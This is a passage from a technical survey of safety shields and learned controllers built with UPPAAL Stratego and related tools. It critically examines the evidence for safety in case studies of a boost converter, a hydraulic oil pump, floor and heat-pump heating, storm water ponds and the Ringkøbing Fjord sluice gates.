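### The boost converter

The industrial boost converter in the 2023 study turns 10 volts into 15. It has a switch, an inductor (a coil that stores energy while current flows through it) and a capacitor at the output. While the switch is closed, the input drives a growing current through the inductor. Meanwhile, the capacitor alone supplies the load, so the output voltage falls. When the switch opens, the inductor releases its energy to the output and recharges the capacitor. In an ideal circuit, the switch must be closed a third of the time to produce 15 volts.

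The power converter's controller can either store energy or release it. It must keep the output between 14.5 and 15.5 volts while minimizing a combination of the accumulated error and the number of switches.

The controller can't respond directly to a change in the load, meaning whatever the converter supplies. Brorholt and colleagues show their shield for an output resistance of 30 ohms, at which the load draws half an ampere. If the resistance fell to 15 ohms, the load would draw one ampere, and the average current in an ideal inductor would have to double from 0.75 to 1.5 amperes. But that current grows only while the switch is closed, and the output voltage falls during that time, so the controller has to let the voltage drop further before it can raise it. A safe state therefore needs enough voltage or current in reserve, and a shield based only on the present voltage would react too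 late.

Halving γ from 0.02 to 0.01 roughly quadrupled the number of cells, so the granularity seems to apply to only two variables, presumably the voltage and the current, with a fixed number of steps for the load. The coarsest grid gave a shield only for n = 2, where sampling had missed transitions.

The million runs without a failure are much less reassuring for the converter than for the cruise control. Brorholt and colleagues report the converter's costs for runs of 120 microseconds. If the safety test used runs of the same length, it covered only two minutes of operation in total, while the cruise control test covered almost four years of driving. A bound of one failure in 189,000 runs would still allow a failure every 23 seconds on average. Lowering the bound to one failure per year of operation would take about 1.4 trillion runs without a failure.

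In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues built another shield for the converter, using UPPAAL Coshy. They describe limits on the current as well as the voltage, so the two shields may enforce slightly different requirements.

| | 2023, γ = 0.02 | 2025, Coshy |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1.7 million | 136,800 |
| Supporting points per dimension | 3 | 3 |
| Random outcomes | systematic sampling or worst case | 20 random draws per point |
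| Time | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Clean test runs | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Coshy took about 33 times as long per cell, probably largely because of the 20 repetitions. The test was also weaker because it used only a hundredth as many runs. But the user no longer has to write sampling code, and the merged shield is much easier to fit into the small controller of a real converter.

### The oil pump

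The oil pump comes from the German company HYDAC. It refills an accumulator from which a machine draws oil. The accumulator also contains a fixed amount of gas that keeps the oil under pressure. More oil means higher pressure, which takes more energy and wears out the machine faster. The controller should therefore keep the volume of oil low while always leaving enough for the machine.

Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, give the details of the original problem. The volume has to stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, and the pump delivers 2.2 litres per second. The machine's consumption repeats every 20 seconds:

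| Seconds in the cycle | Consumption in litres per second |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.5 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.7 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.5 |
| All other times | 0 |

While the machine is drawing oil, the rate can differ from these values by up to 0.1 litres per second. Once the pump switches on or off, it has to stay that way for at least two seconds.

Between seconds 10 and 12, the machine uses oil faster than the pump can deliver it. In the worst case, the volume falls by 0.8 litres even with the pump running, so it must be at least 5.7 litres at second 10. If the controller switches the pump off at second 10, the pump has to stay off for the whole peak. The machine can then use up to 5.2 litres, so switching off is safe only if the volume is at least 10.1 litres. A shield must therefore keep a running pump on if the volume at second 10 is between 5.7 and 10.1 litres.

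In the 2023 version, the shield depends on the volume, the position in the cycle and the state of the pump. The agent can switch the pump on or off, consumption varies randomly, and the quantity to minimize is the volume added up over 120 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues mention the two-second pause only for switching off. Their figure of the shield for a running pump shows one region where switching off could lead to a shortage before the pump can restart, and another where the pump must be switched off to prevent an overflow. The controller can wait until the last moment to prevent an overflow because a running pump can stop at once.

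On the finer grid, increasing n from 2 to 4 made the computation take ten times as long. Sampling three dimensions would have increased the number of simulations only eightfold, so the program probably sampled at least four, such as the volume, the time in the cycle, the time since the last switch and the random consumption.

### How the HYDAC study proved its controller safe

HYDAC already had two controllers. The "Bang-Bang" controller switches the pump on when the volume reaches a minimum and off when it reaches a maximum. The "Smart" controller is a 400-line C program that plans the switching times for each cycle from measurements taken in the previous one. HYDAC's simulations showed no unsafe behaviour, but its engineers couldn't verify the program.

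Cassez and colleagues used three tools in turn to build and assess a better controller:

- UPPAAL Tiga solved a game that covers one cycle, with the volume in steps of 0.1 litres and time in steps of a second or half a second. It looked for a range of starting volumes from which the controller can always get back into that range, with a margin to spare, by the end of the cycle.
- PHAVer, a tool for set-based reachability analysis, checked the resulting controller in continuous time.
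- Simulink simulations measured how much oil the accumulator held on average.

Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Timed Controller Synthesis* that the game alone proves nothing about the real system, because rounding affects both the controller and its environment, so the game is neither an overapproximation nor an underapproximation of that system. They use PHAVer for the proof.

In the version checked in detail, the controller measures the volume once per cycle and then follows one of 14 switching plans. The PHAVer analysis allowed for an error of 0.06 litres in the measurement, 0.01 seconds in the switching times and 0.1 litres per second in the consumption. Starting from any volume between 5.1 and 8.9 litres, the accumulator never held less than 4.97 litres and ended the cycle back in the starting range. The controller can therefore repeat its plans forever without breaking a limit.

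PHAVer also showed that the volume can leave the permitted range after four cycles under a simplified Smart controller that runs the pump at the same times in every cycle. The machine draws oil for ten seconds per cycle, so fluctuations of 0.1 litres per second can shift the volume by up to a litre in each cycle, and this controller never corrects the shift. The full program takes new measurements, so the result doesn't prove that it is unsafe.

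A short random simulation would almost certainly miss the flaw, because random fluctuations mostly cancel out. If the consumption rate took a new random value every second, the volume would fall 0.9 litres or more below plan in only about one cycle in 3.7 billion, and the Simulink runs in the HYDAC study lasted ten cycles.

| Controller | Mean volume in simulation | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bang-Bang | 13.45 litres | Proved with PHAVer |
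| Smart | 11.16 litres | Not proved |
| From the game, half-second steps, 0.4-litre margin | 7.64 litres | Proved with PHAVer |

Zhao, Zhan and colleagues later improved on these results by up to 7.5% in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems* (2012). Because consumption is constant within each phase of the cycle, they could describe the possible volumes exactly and derive the safety conditions by algebra. They rounded values only when searching for the best controller, where a coarse step reduces performance but does not affect safety.

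Sampling avoids much of the work in the HYDAC study, such as reducing the problem to a single cycle, choosing a margin for errors and writing a second model for PHAVer. The HYDAC controller only follows fixed plans, while the shield covers every state on the grid, reacts to the volume at each decision, and lets an agent choose wherever both actions are allowed.

The PHAVer check covers every fluctuation within the limits, including the least likely, over any number of cycles, while the test of the sampled shield covers only random fluctuations over a limited time. If the test runs lasted 120 seconds, like the runs used for the cost figures, each covered six cycles. For a safety-critical pump with equations this simple, the HYDAC approach gives much better evidence, and an engineer could use a set-based tool to check the sampled shield too.

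### What the models leave out

None of the three models includes sensor errors, which can make a shield apply the rule for the wrong cell. HYDAC's sensor can be off by 0.06 litres, so if each cell spans 0.1 litres, the true volume could be in any of up to three cells. An engineer could allow only the actions that are safe in all of them. This would keep the guarantee from the game on cells, but the cells may sometimes have no safe action in common.

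The simulations also apply each action immediately. If Front is reversing at 10 m/s and Ego takes 0.3 seconds to respond, Front travels 3 metres towards Ego in that time, so a distance that the shield classifies as safe may be too short. In the converter, the controller would have to measure the state, look up the allowed actions and move the switch within a small fraction of 120 microseconds.

The pump model includes wear only as a reason to keep the volume low, and the modelled pump does not age. If a worn pump delivered 2 litres per second instead of 2.2, the volume could fall by 1.2 litres during the peak. A shield built for a new pump would still accept 5.7 litres at second 10, so the accumulator could end up at 4.5 litres, below the limit.

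None of the three shields seems to have run on hardware. The 2023 and 2025 papers report only simulations, and none of the five paper abstracts on Brorholt's personal website, which go up to 2026, mentions a physical experiment. The experiments in the code that Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues released for the 2023 study run entirely in software, and the longest takes about 80 hours. They warn that one release of Stratego has a bug related to the cruise-control example, so repeating the simulations depends on using the right version. Cassez and colleagues also measured the performance of their pump controllers only in Simulink, comparing them with HYDAC's models of the two existing controllers.

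## Case studies with repeated online synthesis: floor heating, storm water ponds and sluice gates

Heating a room through the floor or filling a storm water pond takes hours, so there is enough time to learn a new strategy during operation from the latest measurements and forecasts. Since 2016, the Aalborg group has used UPPAAL Stratego to do this for heating systems, ponds and the sluice gates of a fjord. Several of these studies call their strategies safe, but most of them discourage unsafe behaviour only through a penalty in the cost function.

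### The online loop

The controller repeats four steps for as long as the system runs:

1. Read the sensors, such as room temperatures or water levels.
2. Set the model to this state and load the latest forecast.
3. Simulate many runs from there, up to a fixed horizon, and learn a strategy with a low average cost.
4. Follow that strategy until the next one is ready.

Engineers call this kind of scheme model predictive control. The usual version computes the best plan for the current state, carries out only its first action and starts again. Stratego instead learns a strategy that gives an action for every state the system might reach. This takes longer, but the strategy can stay in use for hours. *STOMPC* (Goorden, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) turns this loop into a framework that connects Stratego to an external simulator, so users can test a controller on a different model from the one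 used to learn it.

Computing a single shield in advance would be infeasible for a large house. Suppose a house has eleven heated rooms, and a grid divides each room's temperature into ten intervals. The grid then has 100 billion cells. Each room has a valve that is either open or closed, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible actions. Even with n = 2, each cell has 2,048 supporting points, and every action must be simulated from each of them. At 100,000 simulations a second, computing the transitions would take about 130,000 years.

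The best action also depends on the weather forecast. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) that a controller with the forecast as an input would have to prepare for every possible forecast. Online learning avoids this because every simulated run starts from the present state and uses the present forecast.

The limited horizon creates a new problem. In the canoe example, a canoe 33 metres from the pond can no longer avoid going over the weir, but if the canoeist keeps paddling, this takes eleven periods. A planner with a ten-period horizon would therefore classify paddling as safe. One period later the canoe is at 33.6 metres, and the planner finds no safe plan. A plan must therefore be safe up to its horizon and also end in a state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. Solving the full safety game finds these states.

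### Floor heating in eleven rooms

The first system was a real Danish house with eleven rooms and heating controls from the company Seluxit. Larsen, Mikučionis and colleagues introduced the method in *Online and Compositional Learning of Controllers with Application to Floor Heating* (2016). "Compositional" means Stratego learns the controller in parts. For example, if it handles five rooms and then the other six, it chooses among 32 valve settings and then among 64, instead of among 2,048 at once.

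Agesen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, connected this method to Seluxit's equipment. The residents set a target temperature for each room and time of day. The strategy then minimises

the sum over all rooms of Wᵢ × (Tᵢ − target)², added up over time

where Tᵢ is the temperature of room i and Wᵢ is its importance. The sensors wake up every 15 minutes, and Stratego then computes a new strategy.

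Seluxit's controller opens a room's valve when the room is below its target and closes it otherwise. In the example profile, the living room's target jumps from 18 to 22 °C at two in the afternoon. Seluxit's controller starts heating at two, but the room warms much later because the floor responds slowly. Stratego can start earlier and also accounts for the forecast and the heat that passes between rooms.

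The researchers compared the controllers in simulation, using three days of winter weather from five cities. Stratego reduced the discomfort measure by 38% (in Anadyr) to 52% (in Murmansk) and used 2% to 12% less hot water. It learned from weather forecasts, but the simulation used recorded temperatures, so these results include the effect of real forecast errors. When the researchers randomly changed the heat-exchange constants in Stratego's model by up to 20%, the improvement shrank by at most two percentage points.

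The floor heating system has no safety shield. Its cost function measures comfort, and no rule prevents a room from getting too cold. If Stratego fails to deliver a new strategy before the old one expires, the on-off controller takes over. This fallback protects the residents from a crashed server or a lost connection, but not from a bad strategy that arrives on time.

The physical demonstrator uses a simulated house, which runs 60 times faster than real time. The real parts are a Raspberry Pi computer, a Seluxit gateway, a relay box and one valve. The demonstrator shows that the strategies can operate real devices, but not how warm the rooms of a real house would be.

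*Distributed Synthesis of State-Dependent Switching Control* (Le Coënt, Fribourg and colleagues, 2016) gives a guaranteed strategy for the same house. It divides the house into two groups of rooms and computes a controller for each. If all rooms start between 13.8 and 22 °C, the controllers bring them to between 18 and 22 °C and then keep them between 17.5 and 22.5 °C indefinitely. The computation took about 20 hours.

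Agesen and colleagues dismiss such methods as infeasible because the heating needs a decision every 15 minutes. But a precomputed strategy only has to be looked up during operation, so this objection matters mainly if the strategy must change with each new forecast or temperature profile. A better system might use the guaranteed controllers to enforce a wide temperature range and Stratego to choose within it, but the two halves of the guaranteed controller would first have to leave some choices open.

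### Heat pumps and models fitted from data

The next studies added the price of electricity, which in Denmark changes every hour and is known a day ahead. *A Toolchain for Domestic Heat-Pump Control Using UPPAAL STRATEGO*, by Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues, describes a controller for the heat pump of a virtual four-room house. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the pump to one of eleven levels, including off. Simple thermostats still open and close the room valves.

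Nobody knows the thermal properties of an ordinary house in advance, so the researchers fitted a model to temperature data from a detailed simulator. The model has three temperatures per room, one each for the air, the floor and the surrounding walls, and fitting it took less than seven minutes per room. In most rooms, its predictions were usually within half a degree of the simulator's. The errors were larger in the living room because the model didn't include the heat from cooking.

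Sensors measure only the air temperature, so the controller estimates the floor and wall temperatures by running the model forward from the last known state. Learning takes up to 15 minutes, so the controller first predicts the state 15 minutes ahead and starts learning from that predicted state. It simulates 600 runs of 12 hours each and uses the resulting strategy for the next six hours.

The user chooses how to weigh comfort against cost. In the coldest of four test weeks, Stratego matched the comfort of an on-off controller and cut the heating cost by 33%, from 1,229 to 828 kroner. The average saving over the four weeks was about 39%. The researchers used electricity prices from autumn 2022, when European prices were unusually high and volatile, so a controller that shifts heating to cheap hours might save less in a normal year.

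Comfort is only a term in the cost function. With its weight set low, at 10%, the cost in the coldest week fell to 534 kroner, but discomfort rose to ten times that of the on-off controller. The thermostats can stop a room from overheating, but they can't warm it if the heat pump is off.

The researchers simulated forecast errors by adding random noise of about 1 °C to the recorded weather. These errors mattered little when the user mainly wanted to save money. When only comfort counted, discomfort in the coldest week was 57% of the on-off controller's with a perfect forecast and 66% with a noisy one. The test omits a more important kind of error, because the researchers used the fitted model both to train the controller and to represent the house. For example, the simulated house did not include the effects of cooking that the model had failed to predict.

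*Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building* (Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) studies a real building where six occupied apartments share a heat pump and a 200-litre hot water tank. The researchers had a year of sensor data from the apartments, but they again controlled a fitted model rather than the building itself. Stratego learned a new strategy every 90 minutes, planning 12 hours ahead.

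The existing controller sets the water temperature according to the temperature outside. In one simulated week in January, Stratego provided comparable comfort with 31% less electricity and at 43% lower cost. The cost fell further than the consumption because the heat pump ran more when electricity was cheaper. Part of the saving may come from the comfort measure, which treats a room half a degree too warm the same as one half a degree too cold. A controller can therefore save energy at the same measured comfort by replacing some slightly warm hours with slightly cool ones.

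The year of data also shows how long a fitted model stays accurate. The researchers fitted their model to three weeks of data from March 2022. By 12 April, its average error over a week had exceeded 1 °C in one apartment, and in autumn and winter the errors became large in most apartments. They therefore recommend refitting the model at least every six weeks. Forecast noise was less of a problem, since raising it from 1 to 4 °C reduced the cost saving by at most about one percentage point.

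One of the researchers has since founded a company, CEDAR, which has installed an improved version in several homes. This is the clearest case of field use among the online studies. Hasrat and colleagues report that the company expects a typical household to save 2,000 to 5,000 kroner a year, but they give no measurements from those homes.

### A storm water pond that must not overflow

Storm water ponds collect rain from roads and roofs and release it slowly into a stream. If a pond overflows, the sudden discharge can flood the stream or damage its ecosystem. But a full pond also helps by giving dirt particles more time to sink to the bottom. Most ponds have a fixed outlet. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) replaces this outlet in simulation with a valve that has three settings and can change once an hour.

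The storm water pond's valve was tested on three days of rain from September 2019, with the length and intensity of each shower varying by 10%. The pond overflows when the water is 300 centimetres above its permanent level.

- **Starting at 100 centimetres**, the fixed outlet led to an overflow in one of ten plotted runs, and overflow lasted 1.8 minutes per run on average. None of the ten runs with the learned strategy overflowed, but it kept the water lower, which made the sedimentation cost 22% higher.
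- **Starting at 0 centimetres**, the learned strategy could hold back more water, and the sedimentation cost was 18% lower than with the fixed outlet.
- **Starting at 150 centimetres**, Stratego found no strategy that met the requirement.

The paper defines the problem in the same two stages as the cruise control, a safety game followed by learning. According to a footnote, however, the researchers ran the experiments by adding the safety requirement to the learning query, as the condition that a run ends the three days with zero minutes of overflow. For a single run, this condition is equivalent to the safety requirement, because the overflow time can never decrease. But the learner checks it only on the runs it samples, whereas a safety game covers every run. Tiga couldn't have solved the game for this model, because the water level is a hybrid clock.

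The evidence for safety is therefore statistical, and ten runs without a safety violation are as weak a test here as they were for the cruise control. The learner used 20 runs to evaluate a strategy, and a strategy that overflows 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without an overflow. Goorden and colleagues interpret the failure at 150 centimetres as proof that no safe strategy exists and suggest using it as a flood warning. It could be very useful as a warning, but it is not proof, because a learner can fail to find a strategy that exists.

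The printed model parameters can't be right either. The forecast adds up to about 5.4 millimetres of rain. On the stated catchment of 0.59 hectares, that is 32 cubic metres of water, which would raise a pond of 5,572 square metres by just over half a centimetre, too little to ever make it overflow from 100 centimetres. At least one of the values must be a misprint or have the wrong unit, so the published model file is a better starting point for repeating the experiment.

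An online controller could instead compute a new guaranteed five-hour strategy every hour, like the one Tiga found for a pond with exact formulas. It would still need a rule for how much room the pond must have left after five hours. Without that rule, a strategy could prevent overflow for five hours but leave the pond too full to prevent it afterwards, the same problem as in the canoe example.

### From preventing overflow to minimising it

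In *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*, Kim, Larsen and colleagues use a true online loop to control three ponds that discharge into the same stream near Aarhus. Each pond has an outlet that can be closed, half open or fully open. Every hour, the controller reads the water levels, receives a six-hour rain forecast and learns a new strategy. The study uses the STOMPC framework and tests the controller in a separate storm water simulator. This is a better test than those in the heating studies because the learner's model can mispredict how the simulated ponds behave.

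Here, the cost function includes overflow. While a pond has room, its cost grows at the rate 1 − w/W, where w is the water level and W the maximum, so the cost grows more slowly as the pond fills. Once the pond is full, the cost grows at 10,000 times the difference between inflow and outflow. The stream has a similar penalty.

Minimising overflow instead of requiring that it never happens is useful in a cloudburst, when overflow may be unavoidable. A method that must prevent overflow then returns no strategy, while a method that minimises it still returns a strategy intended to limit the damage. But the result no longer includes any statement about safety. The learner returns a strategy whatever the chance of overflow, so the operators have to run separate tests to estimate that chance. As with the ball, even a high penalty leaves an incentive to take small risks.

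The researchers compared three ways of controlling the ponds during 12 hours of heavy rain:

| Control | Overflow from ponds (m³) | Overflow from stream (m³) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller for all ponds | 0 | 0 | 955 |
| Compositional | 0 | 0 | 503 |
| Separate controllers | 6,019 | 0 | 379 |
| Outlets always half open | 3,826 | 9,443 | – |
| Outlets always fully open | 0 | 12,690 | – |

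A separate controller's model includes its own pond and the stream, but not the other ponds. In the compositional version, the model includes all three ponds. Stratego learns a strategy for one pond at a time, using the most recent strategies for the other two in the model. It goes through all three ponds this way a fixed number of times.

Computing a separate strategy for each pond gives no guarantee, unlike the separate shields for a line of cars. Each strategy is based only on a prediction of how the other ponds will be controlled, and their strategies may change in the next round. Kim and colleagues note that the process might never settle.

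The computing times matter more online than for a precomputed shield. If they cover all twelve hourly updates, the single controller needs about 80 minutes per update, which is too slow for an hourly loop, while the compositional version needs about 42 minutes. These times are for 1,000 learning runs. With 3,000, the compositional version would also be too slow, at 83 minutes per update. The zeros in the table come from one rainstorm, so they show that coordination helped in that storm but are weak evidence of how often the ponds would overflow over several years.

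In all these models, the controller reads the exact water level. *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability* (Kim, Goorden and colleagues, 2024) studies sensors with random errors, for strategies learned once and strategies learned online. It measures how sensitive the strategies are to sensor accuracy, partly to help utilities decide whether a more accurate sensor is worth its price. A learner that trains with noisy readings can become more cautious, but only as far as its cost function rewards caution.

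### The gates of Ringkøbing Fjord

Ringkøbing Fjord is a shallow basin of 290 square kilometres on the Danish west coast. A dam with 14 gates separates it from the North Sea, and human operators decide when to open them. Kristjansen and colleagues turned the Danish Coastal Authority's guidelines into three safety rules:

- The fjord's water level must stay between 0 and 25 centimetres above the Danish reference height. Higher water floods houses, and lower water dries out nesting sites.
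- Seawater may flow in only when the wind is at least 8 m/s, because the wind has to mix it with the fresh water. One gate may stay open for fish in calmer weather.
- All gates must be closed when the levels inside and outside differ by more than a metre, since the force of the water could damage them.

The other goals conflict with each other. Fish need an open gate when the two water levels are nearly equal, but boats need closed gates, because the current through an open gate makes it hard to reach the lock. Every movement also wears the gates.

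The model calculates the flow through the gates as

Q = K × A × √|Δh|

where A is the area of the opening, Δh is the difference between the two levels, and K is 3.8 for water flowing in and 3.5 for water flowing out. Rivers add a fixed average amount for each month. Every ten minutes, the controller opens no gates, one gate or all 14.

The word "safe" in the title covers three rules, which the model enforces in two ways. The wind rule and the one-metre limit are conditions on the actions themselves, so no strategy can break them at a decision point. The model enforces the water level range only through a penalty of 1,000,000 for each minute outside it, compared with 20 for each change of the gates and 1 for each minute in which fish could have passed but all the gates were closed.

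The researchers tested the strategies on three periods of three days from 2018 and compared them with a simple controller based on the authority's guidelines.

| Sea level | Controller | Time in safe range | Lowest and highest level (cm) | Gate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Guidelines | 63% | −0.1 to 7.3 | 26 |
| Normal | Learned | 100% | 4.0 to 7.6 | 40 |
| Low | Guidelines | 82% | −0.2 to 14.7 | 36 |
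| Low | Learned | 100% | 3.5 to 14.7 | 37 |
| High | Guidelines | 77% | 5.5 to 27.0 | 26 |
| High | Learned | 100% | 6.0 to 17.2 | 32 |

Boats waited at most about nine minutes under either controller, and fish could pass for at least 95% of the time when conditions allowed it.

The percentages overstate how badly the guidelines perform. At normal sea levels, the fjord was outside its range more than a third of the time, but only by a millimetre. The simple controller drains water until the level reaches exactly 0, so the level hovers around the limit. Stopping at 1 centimetre would probably fix most of this. The learned strategy's real success is the high-water case, where it lowered the fjord before the sea rose and the peak was almost 10 centimetres lower.

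The 100% scores also depend partly on selection, because the researchers trained three strategies for each period and kept the best. In a second experiment, they trained 50 strategies for each period and each of six penalty sizes. The worst strategy was outside the range about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, again by millimetres. Almost all violations occurred with penalties below 1,000. Some strategies also left a boat waiting for more than 40 minutes.

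Each score comes from 100 simulations that differed only in the arrival of boats. The sea and wind were the same in all 100, so the results cover only three weather histories, and running more simulations would not add any.

The researchers also used those histories as the forecast. During learning, they varied the recorded sea level by up to half a centimetre and the wind by up to 0.5 m/s, drawing a new error every ten minutes. Such errors mostly cancel out. A real forecast is more likely to be wrong for hours, for example because a storm arrives early, and then the fjord might not have been drained in time. The researchers plan to learn a new strategy whenever a new forecast arrives, every six hours, which would correct some of these errors. Learning takes about an hour, so this is feasible, but the reported tests seem to use one strategy for the whole three days.

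Operators still control the gates manually, and the model would need more work before it could take over. It treats the fjord's surface as flat, but strong wind can push the water to one end and make sensor readings differ by 70 centimetres, almost three times the width of the safe range.

Kristjansen and colleagues suggest adding a shield as a next step. The ordinary safety game would have no solution, because the opponent could keep the sea high forever while the rivers filled the fjord. The shield would therefore have to assume a limit on how long high water can last. In an average January, the rivers raise the fjord by about 2.6 centimetres a day when the gates are closed. If high water never lasted more than three days, the fjord would have to be at about 17 centimetres or lower when the high water began, and lower still to allow for heavy rain.
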